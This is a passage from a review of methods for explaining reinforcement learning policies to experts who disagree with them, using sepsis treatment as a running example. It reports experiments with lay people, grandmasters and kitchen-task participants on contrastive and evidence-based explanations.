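Such a chart is more useful for comparing two patients. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which sets out a formal account based on Lipton's work, distinguishes "why P rather than Q?" from "why P but Q?". A doctor is asking the second question when the model recommends fluid for one patient and a vasopressor for another who seemed similar. The chart may help the doctor find where the two patients' measurements differ.

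Mishra and colleagues built PolicyExplainer, a tool that lets users ask why a policy did not take a different action. It answers using a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about measurements, fitted to the policy's choices. In an HIV treatment task, the tree shows which values of measurements such as the number of infected white blood cells lead the policy to choose each drug. But a doctor cannot learn from those values why another drug would be worse for a particular patient.

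Part of the difficulty comes from reinforcement learning itself. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) point out in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a trained policy records which actions are preferable but not why. Rewards often arrive late, so the action that mattered most may have brought no immediate reward.

The policy's goals also affect its choices. Jasmina Gajcin's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to slow down because it puts speed ahead of safety, which a list of sensor readings would not reveal. Gajcin also warns against explanations of the form "the model would have chosen your action if these readings had been different", because the altered situation may be unreachable from the present one, like a chess position that resembles the one on the board but could never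 follow from it.

### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition shows what each action gains and loses. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into types that people recognise and have the model learn a separate action value for each type. The parts add up to the ordinary action value:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

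Suppose a policy recommends a vasopressor, but the doctor wants to give more fluid. The policy's reward is split into two types. One covers blood pressure over the next few hours, and the other covers fluid overload, the harm done later by excess fluid in the lungs and other tissues. Any numbers in this example are invented.

| | Blood pressure now | Later fluid overload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
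| Vasopressor (the policy's choice) | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| More fluid (the doctor's choice) | 6 | −9 | −3 |
| Advantage of the vasopressor | −2 | +7 | +5 |

The doctor is right that fluid will do more for the blood pressure over the next few hours. If the doctor saw only the totals, 2 against −3, the model would seem not to account for this. The separate parts show that the model also predicts this benefit, and that the disagreement is about the later harm.

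The doctor can then reconsider that harm or challenge the −9. Perhaps the patient is on dialysis, which removes excess fluid, and the model has no record of it. The doctor might also accept all four predictions but think the reward gives fluid overload too much weight, which is a disagreement about goals.

The chart becomes hard to read with ten or more reward types, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also compute a shorter version, which they call a minimal sufficient explanation. It lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, then the fewest disadvantages needed to show why the list of advantages could not be shorter.

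Suppose the example has three more types. The vasopressor is better by 2 points for the kidneys and by 1 for heart rhythm, but worse by 1 for blood flow to the fingers. Its disadvantages now add up to 3 points, and the 7-point advantage on fluid overload outweighs them by itself. The short version would therefore mention only fluid overload and the largest disadvantage, the lower blood pressure. That is enough for a doctor who objected because of the blood pressure, but it omits the concern of a doctor who was worried about the patient's fingers. A tool for experts should always include the type the expert has raised.

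The parts can also be wrong when the total seems reasonable. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an earlier method, HRA, which learns each part as if that part alone will decide all later actions. An agent moved around a grid to collect gold and treasure, and reaching the treasure ended the run. The HRA agent stayed on the square next to the treasure, repeatedly walking into a wall, and never fetched the gold or took the treasure. It estimated that it could still get both, so ending the run seemed to mean losing the gold.

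A sepsis policy trained this way could make a similar mistake. Its blood pressure value would assume that every later dose aims only at blood pressure, while its fluid overload value would assume that every later dose aims only at avoiding overload. No single course of treatment could achieve both. The method that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend first finds the next action with the best total, a*, and then updates every part on the assumption that the policy will take it:

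Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a*)

Here c is the reward type, r_c is the reward of that type just received, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that every part converges to its correct value if each state-action pair has its own table entry and standard learning conditions hold. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues extended the idea in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* to actor-critic methods, which train a policy and its value estimates at the same time.

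Developers have to choose the reward types before training. The AI Clinician's only reward was survival after 90 days, so its values would decompose into a single part. The later policy for starting vasopressin would suit decomposition better, since its reward combined survival with blood pressure and organ function.

A value can also be split by time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) explains an action by the sequence of outcomes the model predicts will follow it. This would suit a doctor who knows that fluid overload is harmful but expects it to appear much later than it does.

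### Simulated consequences

An explanation based on action values may not account for the expert's actual plan. For example, the app's value for going straight on did not account for the driver's own route round the bridge.

The method described by van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, lets the user ask about a whole plan:

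1. The user describes the plan, for example "go straight on, then take the back road round the bridge".
2. The method adds a bonus to the value of each action in the plan, large enough to make it preferable to the model's own choice.
3. A transition model, which predicts the next state from the present state and the action, simulates the policy and the user's plan from the same starting point.
4. Classifiers translate the simulated states into terms the user knows, such as "waiting in a queue".
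5. The user sees the consequences that occur under one plan and not under the other.

The bonus shrinks as the simulation moves away from the starting state. Its weight is exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the start and σ sets how quickly the bonus fades. The weight is 37% at a distance of σ and 2% at twice that distance, so the simulation gradually returns to following the policy. This lets a driver propose only the next few turns without specifying the rest of the trip.

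A simulation could also follow a conditional plan, such as the sepsis clinician's idea of adding noradrenaline only if fluid failed. The model would need to record how the patient responded and use short enough time steps. The AI Clinician's four-hour steps are too long.

The simplest version of the method follows the most probable next state at every step, which can hide serious risks. Suppose the doctor's plan calls for three doses of fluid, each with a 20% chance of causing breathing trouble. The most probable path contains no breathing trouble, yet the chance of at least one episode is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the simulation can instead track every possible next state and its probability. This seems essential for medical decisions, where the rare outcome is often the one in dispute.

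Simulations can also be used to find alternatives that nobody has suggested. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a method that searches for small changes to a sequence of insulin doses that would have led to better results. An expert could use such a search to check whether the policy or their own plan needed adjusting. In tests on a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, the method found improvements in more than half of the cases. A doctor has less reason to believe a simulation based on the AI Clinician's transition probabilities, because these come from the hospital records whose gaps its critics complained about.

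Methods that explain a policy by its expected outcomes more often use the states it is predicted to reach than the rewards it is predicted to receive. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counted 16 such works that used states and 10 that used rewards.

### Model reconciliation

Sometimes the expert reasons well from a mistaken premise. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as finding the smallest correction to the person's beliefs that makes the plan look best to them.

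One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who does not know this expects the robot to move a block in three steps: pick it up, drive and put it down. The robot adds a fourth step by tucking in its arm before driving. If every step counts equally, the robot seems to have wasted one.

The person is missing three facts. Driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered body, and tucking the arm also lowers the body. The algorithm starts from the person's beliefs and adds one missing fact at a time. After each addition, it works out the cheapest plan under the corrected beliefs. It stops when the robot's plan costs no more than that:

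cost of the robot's plan under the corrected beliefs = lowest cost of any plan under the corrected beliefs

The robot needs to mention only the first of the three facts, that driving requires a tucked arm. Once the person knows this, they can see that the three-step plan won't work and that the robot's four-step plan is the shortest one that does.

A minimal correction may stop working when the person learns more about the robot. In an example from *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered body. They still don't know that tucking the arm lowers the body, so the robot's plan now seems to be missing a step. The robot could have prevented this by explaining at the start that driving requires a lowered body and that tucking the arm lowers it. Its plan would then have made sense whatever else the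 person learned about the robot.

In a hospital, the smallest correction might be a single fact about the patient. Suppose a doctor wants to give fluid because they believe the patient has received only one litre, when the ambulance crew gave two more. If the doctor knew the total was three litres, their own rules would lead them to give a vasopressor, as the policy recommends. Telling them about the extra two litres would settle the disagreement without any discussion of action values.

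The person may also be mistaken about the goal. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes RARE, a method by Tabrez and colleagues that uses explanations to correct a collaborator's idea of what the task rewards.

Model reconciliation requires knowing what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has a record of the person's beliefs, written in the same formal language as its own, and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. Nobody has such a record of a doctor's beliefs about sepsis. If the algorithm relies on a wrong estimate of those beliefs, it may explain something the doctor already knows and miss the belief that is mistaken.

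Asking the expert for the foil, the alternative they expected, reduces what an explanation has to show. In a version described in Sreedharan and colleagues' book, the person names the plans they expected, and the explanation only has to correct their understanding enough that the robot's plan looks at least as good as those. If the explanation doesn't satisfy them, they can name another plan. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the user's question into a constraint on the planner. For example, a doctor who asks "Why not fluid first?" would see the best plan that starts with fluid and could compare it with the original.

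Model reconciliation always corrects the person's beliefs to bring them closer to the model. If someone had used it to explain the pneumonia rule that linked asthma to a lower risk of death, it would have treated the doctors' correct belief that asthmatic patients needed extra care as an error. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a dialogue in which the person argues that the robot's model should change, but their algorithm does not implement it.

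### Evidence for and against the expert's hypothesis

The methods described so far usually defend a recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller objects that contrastive explanations are a form of persuasion, because they give only evidence for the machine's choice and against the others. They don't help experts discover when their own alternative is better.

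Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always gives an opinion and then defends it. Prudence asks what you propose and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any other option you raise. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

Miller calls decision support in the style of Prudence "evaluative AI". The tool may narrow the options, but it does not have to recommend one. The expert chooses a hypothesis to examine, sees the evidence for and against it, and decides whether to keep it or try another.

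Miller illustrates this with a prototype for diagnosing skin lesions. The screen highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, can select it. The lesion's position on the back, its colour, its scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

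A 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, cited by Miller, gives one reason to expect that addressing the expert's own hypothesis will help. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on one explanation of a problem did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better.

Weight of evidence, one of the techniques Miller suggests using, measures how strongly a finding e favours a hypothesis h over its negation:

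weight of evidence = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

Suppose the hypothesis is that a patient's blood pressure will rise after more fluid, and a finding occurs in 60% of patients for whom this is true and in 20% of the others. The finding's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these percentages, which is ln 3, or about 1.10. A positive weight favours the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means that the finding is irrelevant.

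The weight shows how much the doctor's confidence should change. If the doctor starts with a probability of 25%, the odds are 1 to 3. The finding multiplies the odds by 3, to even odds, so the probability rises to 50%.

Suppose a second finding occurs in 10% of patients for whom h is true and 40% of the others. Its ratio is one quarter and its weight is −1.39. The two weights add up to −0.29, and the doctor's probability falls to 20%, slightly below where it started. Because the weights are separate, the doctor can see which finding supports the hypothesis and which outweighs it. The absence of a finding is also evidence. If the doctor looks for the first finding and does not see it, the ratio is 40% to 80%, or one half, and the weight is −0.69.

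Weights can be added like this only if the findings are independent both among patients for whom h is true and among those for whom it is false. Otherwise, two signs of the same underlying problem would count twice. A radiologist makes a similar mistake by treating an AI's reading of a shadow as a second opinion, which counts the same shadow twice.

Weight of evidence is easier to apply to a diagnosis than to a treatment. Researchers can often confirm a past diagnosis and count how many patients with that disease had a given finding. But if h is "this patient is more likely to survive with fluid than with a vasopressor", no past record shows whether h was true, because each patient received only one course of treatment. The 60% and 20% would have to come from a model of what would have happened under the other treatment, and that model could be wrong.

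Miller also warns that experts who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes effort. The approach is meant for medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up infrequently enough for the expert to explore the options. The breast radiologists who spent less than three minutes on each patient would probably not have had time for it.

### Matching the method to the mistaken belief

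Three doctors may all reject the same vasopressor and ask for more fluid, but for different mistaken reasons.

| What the doctor wrongly believes | Kind of belief | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| "She has had only one litre of fluid." | Present state | Model reconciliation: the ambulance crew gave two more |
| "More fluid will keep her pressure up overnight." | Consequences | Simulated consequences: the pressure falls again within hours in most simulations |
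| "A bit too much fluid does little harm." | Later costs | Reward decomposition: −9 for fluid overload against −2 |

Weight of evidence also suits mistakes about the present state, particularly when nobody can look up the answer. For example, a doctor may be wrong about whether a patient's heart is failing, and several uncertain findings may bear on the question.

An explanation that addresses the wrong belief can make matters worse. The doctor who thinks the patient has had only one litre will find a value of −9 for fluid overload absurd, and may conclude that the model is broken. A doctor who knows about all three litres but underestimates the harm will learn nothing from a reminder of the total.

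A tool could find where the disagreement lies by asking the doctor to estimate how much fluid the patient has had, what the blood pressure will be in four hours, and how likely breathing trouble is tomorrow. The explanation could then start with the first answer that differs greatly from the model's. The doctor may also be right, and the model may have the wrong fluid total.

People may need more than one kind of explanation at once. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2019) found in an experiment with 124 participants that charts of decomposed rewards significantly improved understanding only when combined with maps of what the agent was attending to.

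### Wrong models and missing words

Most of these methods use the model to predict consequences, so they repeat its errors in a more convincing form. In the earlier example of confounding, the model learned never to give a helpful drug because doctors had given it mostly to the sickest patients. If a doctor asked why the model did not recommend the drug, a simulation would show 34% of treated patients dying, compared with 18% of untreated ones. This answer addresses the doctor's hypothesis directly and is based on real records, but it is wrong about the drug's effect.

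Decomposing the reward would not help, because each part would contain the same error. If the doctor objects that the treated patients were sicker, the developers should investigate the objection before anyone tries to explain it away.

A model's reasons may also be hard to express in the expert's terms. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) developed a method for this problem and tested it on games including Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character must reach a key without touching a skull. The user supplies concepts, such as "the skull is on the left" or "the character is on a ladder", and a classifier learns to recognise each one in the game's internal states.

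The user proposes a foil, which is an alternative action such as walking left instead of jumping over the skull. The system tries the move, and it fails. To explain the failure, the system lists the concepts that are absent at that moment, since one of them may be a requirement for moving left. It then samples nearby situations in which moving left works, and rules out any concept that is also absent in one of those. The remaining concept, "no skull on the left", becomes the explanation, because moving left requires it.

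Other foils would work but cost more than the system's plan. In a modified version of the game, the user could suggest attacking the skull. The system's plan costs 20 in total, and the system explains that attacking when the skull is on the left costs at least 500. If the foil is at least as good as the plan, the system could switch to it.

When the system has ruled out every concept, it reports that the user's vocabulary is insufficient, which is more honest than offering the closest available reason. The user could then add concepts and let the system try again.

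The problem is harder when the expert's cue is missing from the data. A nurse may say that an infant "looks wrong", and developers could try to train a classifier to recognise this. But if the nurse is responding to the infant's skin colour and the model has only laboratory results, the classifier has nothing to learn from. No explanation drawn from those results can show that the nurse is mistaken about what the colour means. The hospital would first have to record skin colour.

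### Changing the behaviour to fit the expectation

Developers can also leave the expert's beliefs alone and make the model behave more as the expert expects. Sreedharan and colleagues call this explicable planning in their book. The planner adds a penalty to each plan's cost based on how far the plan is from what the person expects, then chooses the plan with the lowest total.

Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning. In their example, a drone flies in a strong wind that an observer doesn't know about. The observer expects it to fly straight, which the wind makes impossible. A wide curve would be the most efficient route, but a zigzag stays closer to the straight line and looks more normal. Gong and Zhang learn what people expect by asking them which of two behaviours is more expected, then reward the drone both for doing its job and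 for behaving as expected.

A weight, λ, sets how much the doctor's expectations count. Each option's score is its action value minus λ times its distance from what the doctor expects. An illustration with invented numbers could add a third option to the sepsis example, combining the vasopressor with a little fluid.

| Treatment | Action value | Distance from expectation | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 3 |
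|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor only | 2 | 5 | 2 | −0.5 | −13 |
| Vasopressor and a little fluid | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| More fluid | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

When λ is 0, the model doesn't account for the doctor's expectations and recommends the vasopressor alone. At 0.5, it recommends the combination, which lowers the value by 1 point. At 3, it recommends what the doctor would have done without it, so the patient gains nothing from the model. The clinician who wanted the AI Clinician to agree with doctors' past decisions 95% of the time was asking for a model close to this last one.

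A compromise can still be worth making if the doctor would reject the best treatment. Suppose the doctor accepts the vasopressor alone in 30% of cases and otherwise gives more fluid. The average value is then 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.5. If the doctor accepts the combination in 90% of cases, the average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. Explaining the case for the vasopressor alone would do better than the compromise only if it raised acceptance above 72%.

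Changing the behaviour also leaves the mistaken belief in place, so the model has to make the same sacrifice for every later patient. The drone's observer could learn about the wind from one sentence and would then have no reason to prefer the zigzag. Sreedharan and colleagues' book also describes planners that correct some of a person's beliefs and adapt the plan to the rest, which makes sense when the person doesn't have time for a full explanation.

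## Experiments on explanations that challenge a person's hypothesis

In the first sepsis experiment, clinicians reported more confidence in the model's advice when it came with an explanation, but they did not agree with it more often. None of those explanations addressed the treatment the clinician had in mind. Other experiments have tested explanations that compare the model's answer with the one a person is likely to give, or that set out the evidence for every possible answer. In the largest of these, people who received such explanations later made better decisions on their own but were no better at noticing when the model was wrong. Nearly all the participants in these other experiments were lay people.

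### Correcting a predicted mistake

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 628 American adults recruited online. Participants read descriptions of fictional people and chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for each. The researchers wanted a task that needs no training but, like choosing a treatment, involves several competing considerations. Lay people working alone chose the best exercise only about 30% of the time.

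One of the fictional people is Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. Its unilateral explanation covers the intensity of pilates, its benefits for muscle and flexibility, and the option of doing it indoors in a group. The contrastive explanation compares pilates with resistance training, which many people would choose for Natalie. Resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do much more for her flexibility.

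Buçinca and colleagues trained a model on other lay people's unaided answers to predict the most likely wrong answer, which they used as the foil so that they didn't have to ask each participant. One group saw explanations with this foil, and a second group saw the same kind of explanation with a foil picked at random. A third group answered first and then saw an explanation that compared the AI's choice with theirs.

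Everyone answered five questions without help, then 14 with the assistance assigned to their group, then five more without help. The table shows the scores on the last five, adjusted for scores on the first five. The effect size is the difference from the group without assistance, measured in standard deviations.

| Assistance on the 14 questions | Correct on the last five questions | Effect size |
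|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 0.30 |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 0.40 |
| Contrastive, participant's own answer as foil | 43% | 0.47 |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 0.65 |

People who had seen contrastive explanations with a predicted foil did significantly better than those who had seen unilateral ones, answering an average of 0.4 more questions correctly out of five (effect size 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). While they had the AI's help, they chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 58% for people with unilateral explanations, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

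The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that the foil has to match what the person is thinking. The predicted foil did better than the random one by 0.26 standard deviations, an only marginally significant difference. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was usually a reasonable choice for the fictional person, whereas a random treatment for a real patient could be absurd.

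Participants whose own answer was used as the foil did not learn significantly more than the unilateral group, although theirs was the only foil that needed no guessing and so should have worked best. They also did not learn significantly less than the predicted-foil group, so there may be no difference between the two. But they clearly liked the experience less, and felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw a contrastive explanation before answering. An expert might also find it easier to accept a correction of what "many people" would do than of their own decision.

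In the predicted-foil group, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% of the last five questions right, compared with 42% for those who scored low. The questionnaire measures how willing people are to weigh evidence against their own beliefs, so the people who were probably hardest to persuade gained the least. Nobody tested whether the gains lasted beyond the session.

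### Evidence about every answer

Miller proposed that a tool should provide evidence for and against the options instead of defending a recommendation. Le, Miller and colleagues tested this in *Towards the New XAI* (2024) with 302 lay people from the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, using six features such as its age, location and quality of construction.

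One group saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it from each feature. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction. Participants did not know that the researchers had chosen the houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
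|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Gave a different answer when the model was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The Brier score measures whether people are confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. It is the average of (c − a)², where c is the likelihood a person gives their answer and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who is 80% sure scores 0.04 for a right answer and 0.64 for a wrong one. The third group did significantly better than both of the others, but not well. A person who gave every answer a likelihood of 50% would have scored 0.25.

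Hiding the prediction seems to be why people repeated fewer of the model's errors, because the two groups without a prediction repeated them about equally often. People who saw the evidence on all three prices rejected far fewer correct predictions than people who saw evidence without knowing what it was evidence for. They also took no longer than the other groups, about 18 minutes in all, although Miller had warned that weighing evidence takes effort.

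Whether this kind of support is better than a plain recommendation depends on how accurate the model is. People who saw all the evidence were 20.6 percentage points less likely to repeat a model's error than people who saw the prediction, but 6.6 points more likely to reject a correct prediction. Each person judged six houses for which the prediction was wrong and six for which it was correct, so those who saw the evidence repeated about 1.2 fewer errors and rejected about 0.4 more correct predictions on average.

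If the model were right about 90 houses in every 100 and people behaved in the same way, withholding its recommendation would lead them to repeat about two fewer errors but reject about six more correct predictions. If people kept repeating errors and rejecting correct predictions at the same rates, withholding the recommendation could increase the number of right answers only if the model's accuracy were below about 76%. The true limit would be lower, because a person who avoids the model's wrong answer may choose the other wrong one. People might behave differently if they knew how accurate the model was, but this calculation shows why results from an experiment with so many planted errors may not carry over to a good policy.

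In a second experiment, 95 other people did the same task and explained each answer in writing. Those who saw a prediction often checked it against the features of the house and overrode it when the two seemed to conflict. One wrote that "the decision aid is mistaken" because it had overlooked the age of a very old house. People who saw evidence on all three prices referred to that evidence more often. They also noticed when two prices had almost equal support, which they could not have seen from a single recommendation.

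### Predicting what a policy will do

The exercise and house-price experiments involved single decisions. For learned policies, researchers often test an explanation by asking people to predict the policy's next action. People can predict the action correctly without agreeing with it, but someone who keeps predicting the wrong action has probably not understood why the policy acts as it does.

Anderson and colleagues studied 124 people at Oregon State University who had never studied computer science or taken a course in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple war game in which it had to attack one of four objects on each of 14 turns. Each turn, they predicted the target, saw what the agent did, and then received any explanation assigned to their group. One group saw a reward decomposition, which charted the gains and losses the agent expected from each target. Another saw maps of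 the parts of the game that most affected those estimates. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

Afterwards, all participants described how the agent made its decisions. Only the combination of reward charts and maps led to significantly better descriptions than no explanation. In a separate comparison, participants who had seen reward charts, with or without maps, gave better descriptions than those who had not.

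But when the agent's choice went against people's intuitions, every group predicted it less accurately than they would have by guessing randomly among the four targets. On one turn, for example, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting a friendly unit, and 77% of participants predicted wrongly. Most of them expected it to attack a tank that was threatening its allies or was nearly destroyed. Accuracy did not improve over the 14 turns in any group, so repeated explanations did not teach people to anticipate the surprising choices, which are the ones that lead experts to override a policy.

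On three of the turns, people who had seen both kinds of explanation predicted the agent's actions least accurately, and those who had seen neither predicted them best. Some people with both explanations tried to take everything into account, while people without explanations used a simple rule that happened to work, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times in the other three groups combined.

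A small experiment in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Mansi and colleagues, 2022) came closer to challenging a mistaken expectation. Its 81 lay participants saw a map on which an agent had to reach a green square. Some of the coloured shapes on the map were dangerous, but participants did not know which. They predicted whether the agent would go up or down, and the researchers then chose the dangerous shapes so that the prediction was always wrong. After an explanation, participants made two more predictions on new maps with the same dangers.

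| Explanation | People who got both later predictions right |
|---|---|
| Experiential: "going up feels safer" because the other path passes dangerous blue obstacles | 86% |
| Average action values of the two paths, such as 9.85 and 9.69 | 67% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63% |
| None | 55% |

The experiential explanations came from extra models trained alongside the agent. Each model learned how strongly one source of reward affected different parts of the map. People who saw these explanations did significantly better than people who saw none. They also did better than people who saw the other two kinds of explanation, but that difference could have been due to chance because each group had only about 20 people.

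The explanation with action values was also contrastive, because it compared the agent's path with the one the participant had expected. It probably helped less because participants could not tell from the values 9.85 and 9.69 that blue obstacles were dangerous. An explanation has to supply the fact the person is missing, and naming the alternative they expected does not do this by itself. The result is also weak evidence about how to change firm beliefs, because the participants' first predictions were blind guesses that they had no reason to defend.

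The experiential explanations could have misled people too, because the extra models only approximated the agent. Alabdulkarim and colleagues found that the combined models would have chosen the same action as the agent 72% of the time, and more than 90% of the time in places where a reward had a strong influence.

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* found that contrast can even make a policy harder to follow. Participants first memorised a simple rule that a player called Alice used to move through a maze. They then used a decision tree to predict another player's next move. Every branch of the complete tree ended in a move, but some branches of the contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice", so participants had to recall what Alice would do.

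People answered significantly faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when the complete tree was smaller. When the contrastive tree was smaller, there was no clear difference. The contrastive tree was never significantly better on speed, accuracy or perceived difficulty. The results come from 51 people recruited online, after the researchers excluded 36 others who failed the practice questions.

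This experiment does not contradict the one on exercise, because its trees described what a player would do without giving reasons, and Alice's rule was not something the participants themselves believed. The result suggests that keeping a foil in mind takes effort, though it would take less for doctors when the foil is their own treatment plan.

### Grandmasters and kitchen managers

People can also learn from a policy by seeing what it does in well-chosen situations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with four of the world's top chess grandmasters. The policy came from AlphaZero, a system that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

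In one position, most players would continue their attack on the right-hand side of the board by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the first row to regroup its pieces on the left. According to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps the advantage. A strong player who saw only the queen move might well think it a waste of time.

The researchers did not pick such positions by hand. They looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, in four steps:

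1. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts, each represented by a pattern in the network's internal activity. The search covered the sequences of moves that AlphaZero considered, so a concept could represent a plan as well as a feature of one position. It favoured the simplest pattern that met the requirements.
2. They kept only concepts containing information that was present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human games.
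3. They tested whether each concept could help another AI that did not already know it, and discarded those that could not.
4. They found positions that illustrated each remaining concept and turned them into puzzles.

The four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of the same concepts. Afterwards, all four were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. Their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans behind those moves, although the researchers had not put the concepts into words and had relied on the players to recognise what the examples had in common.

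Schut and colleagues suggest that the new concepts were often familiar ideas used in positions where people would not expect them. People learn from experience which ideas are relevant in which positions, while AlphaZero lacked these habits. If this is right, an expert may understand every part of a surprising recommendation without ever having considered it. For example, the sepsis clinician who objected to starting with vasopressors knew what the drugs do, but had a firm rule about when to use them.

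The study is the best evidence that explanations drawn from a policy can teach experts something they would not have thought of, but it is limited because a before-and-after comparison of four players cannot separate the effect of AlphaZero's moves from the effect of practice. The grandmasters also lacked the main reason for refusing a policy's advice, because they knew that AlphaZero was stronger than any human and could check its plans by working through the moves. A doctor using a policy learned from hospital records does not know that it is better than a human and cannot check its advice in this way.

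Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, tested much simpler advice on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants ran a virtual kitchen in which three workers had different skills. They assigned the steps of each order, such as cooking a burger, to finish all the orders quickly. Sometimes it was better to leave a worker idle until a suitable job came up than to assign a job the worker would do slowly, even though leaving the worker idle looks wrong if one considers only the next step.

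The researchers trained a policy for the kitchen with reinforcement learning, then searched for a single tip of the form "if this is the situation, do that". They chose the tip that would most improve people's results:

best tip = the tip ρ with the highest J(π_H ⊕ ρ)

Here π_H is the way people already play, estimated from records of earlier games. The symbol ⊕ means that people follow the tip whenever it applies and otherwise play as before, and J is the expected total reward.

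Correcting a rare disagreement with the policy can save more time than correcting the most common one. Suppose that people depart from the policy 40 times in a game by choosing a slightly slower worker, losing one second each time, and five times by starting the wrong dish, losing 30 seconds each time. A tip about choosing workers would save at most 40 seconds, while a tip about choosing dishes would save up to 150. When experts override a policy in many small ways, it might likewise be enough to explain the policy's choice in the few cases that most affect the outcome.

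Estimating J is difficult for the same reason as off-policy evaluation, because a person who follows the tip will get into situations that do not appear in the records. The researchers therefore had to approximate the tip's effect.

Some participants played three identical rounds. Others played two ordinary rounds and then four more after the chef left. The second version was harder because people had to unlearn what had worked before. In both versions, people who received the algorithm's tip did substantially better than those who received no tip. They also did better than people who received tips chosen in simpler ways, including by how often people's choices differed from the policy's.

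Participants did not follow the tips blindly. Their compliance varied, and the researchers found it hard to predict. With experience, participants came to understand why the tips worked and made improvements that the tips did not mention. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the approach works as long as people can understand both the tips and the reasons for them.

Participants could try the tip and see within minutes whether it worked. Doctors treating sepsis can't do that, so a tip for them would need more supporting evidence.

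### When the model is wrong

Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong advice. In the exercise experiment, the AI was designed to give wrong advice on four of the 14 questions. Participants followed that advice 58% of the time with either unilateral explanations or contrastive explanations that used a predicted foil, and 54% of the time with a random foil, which was not a significant difference. On those four questions, people with AI support chose the best exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI.

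The design may have made the contrastive explanations look less useful than they could be. When the AI was wrong, its foil was an even worse exercise, so participants chose the better of two poor options. Buçinca and colleagues do not know what would happen if the foil were better than the AI's choice, which is the case that matters most for an expert who is right to object.

Earlier studies had found that people follow an AI's bad advice less often if they commit to an answer before seeing a unilateral explanation. In this experiment, people who answered first followed bad advice 59% of the time, as often as everyone else. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the explanations were more persuasive because they gave reasons why the participant's own answer was inferior. When that answer was right and the AI was wrong, the participant read an argument for abandoning it.

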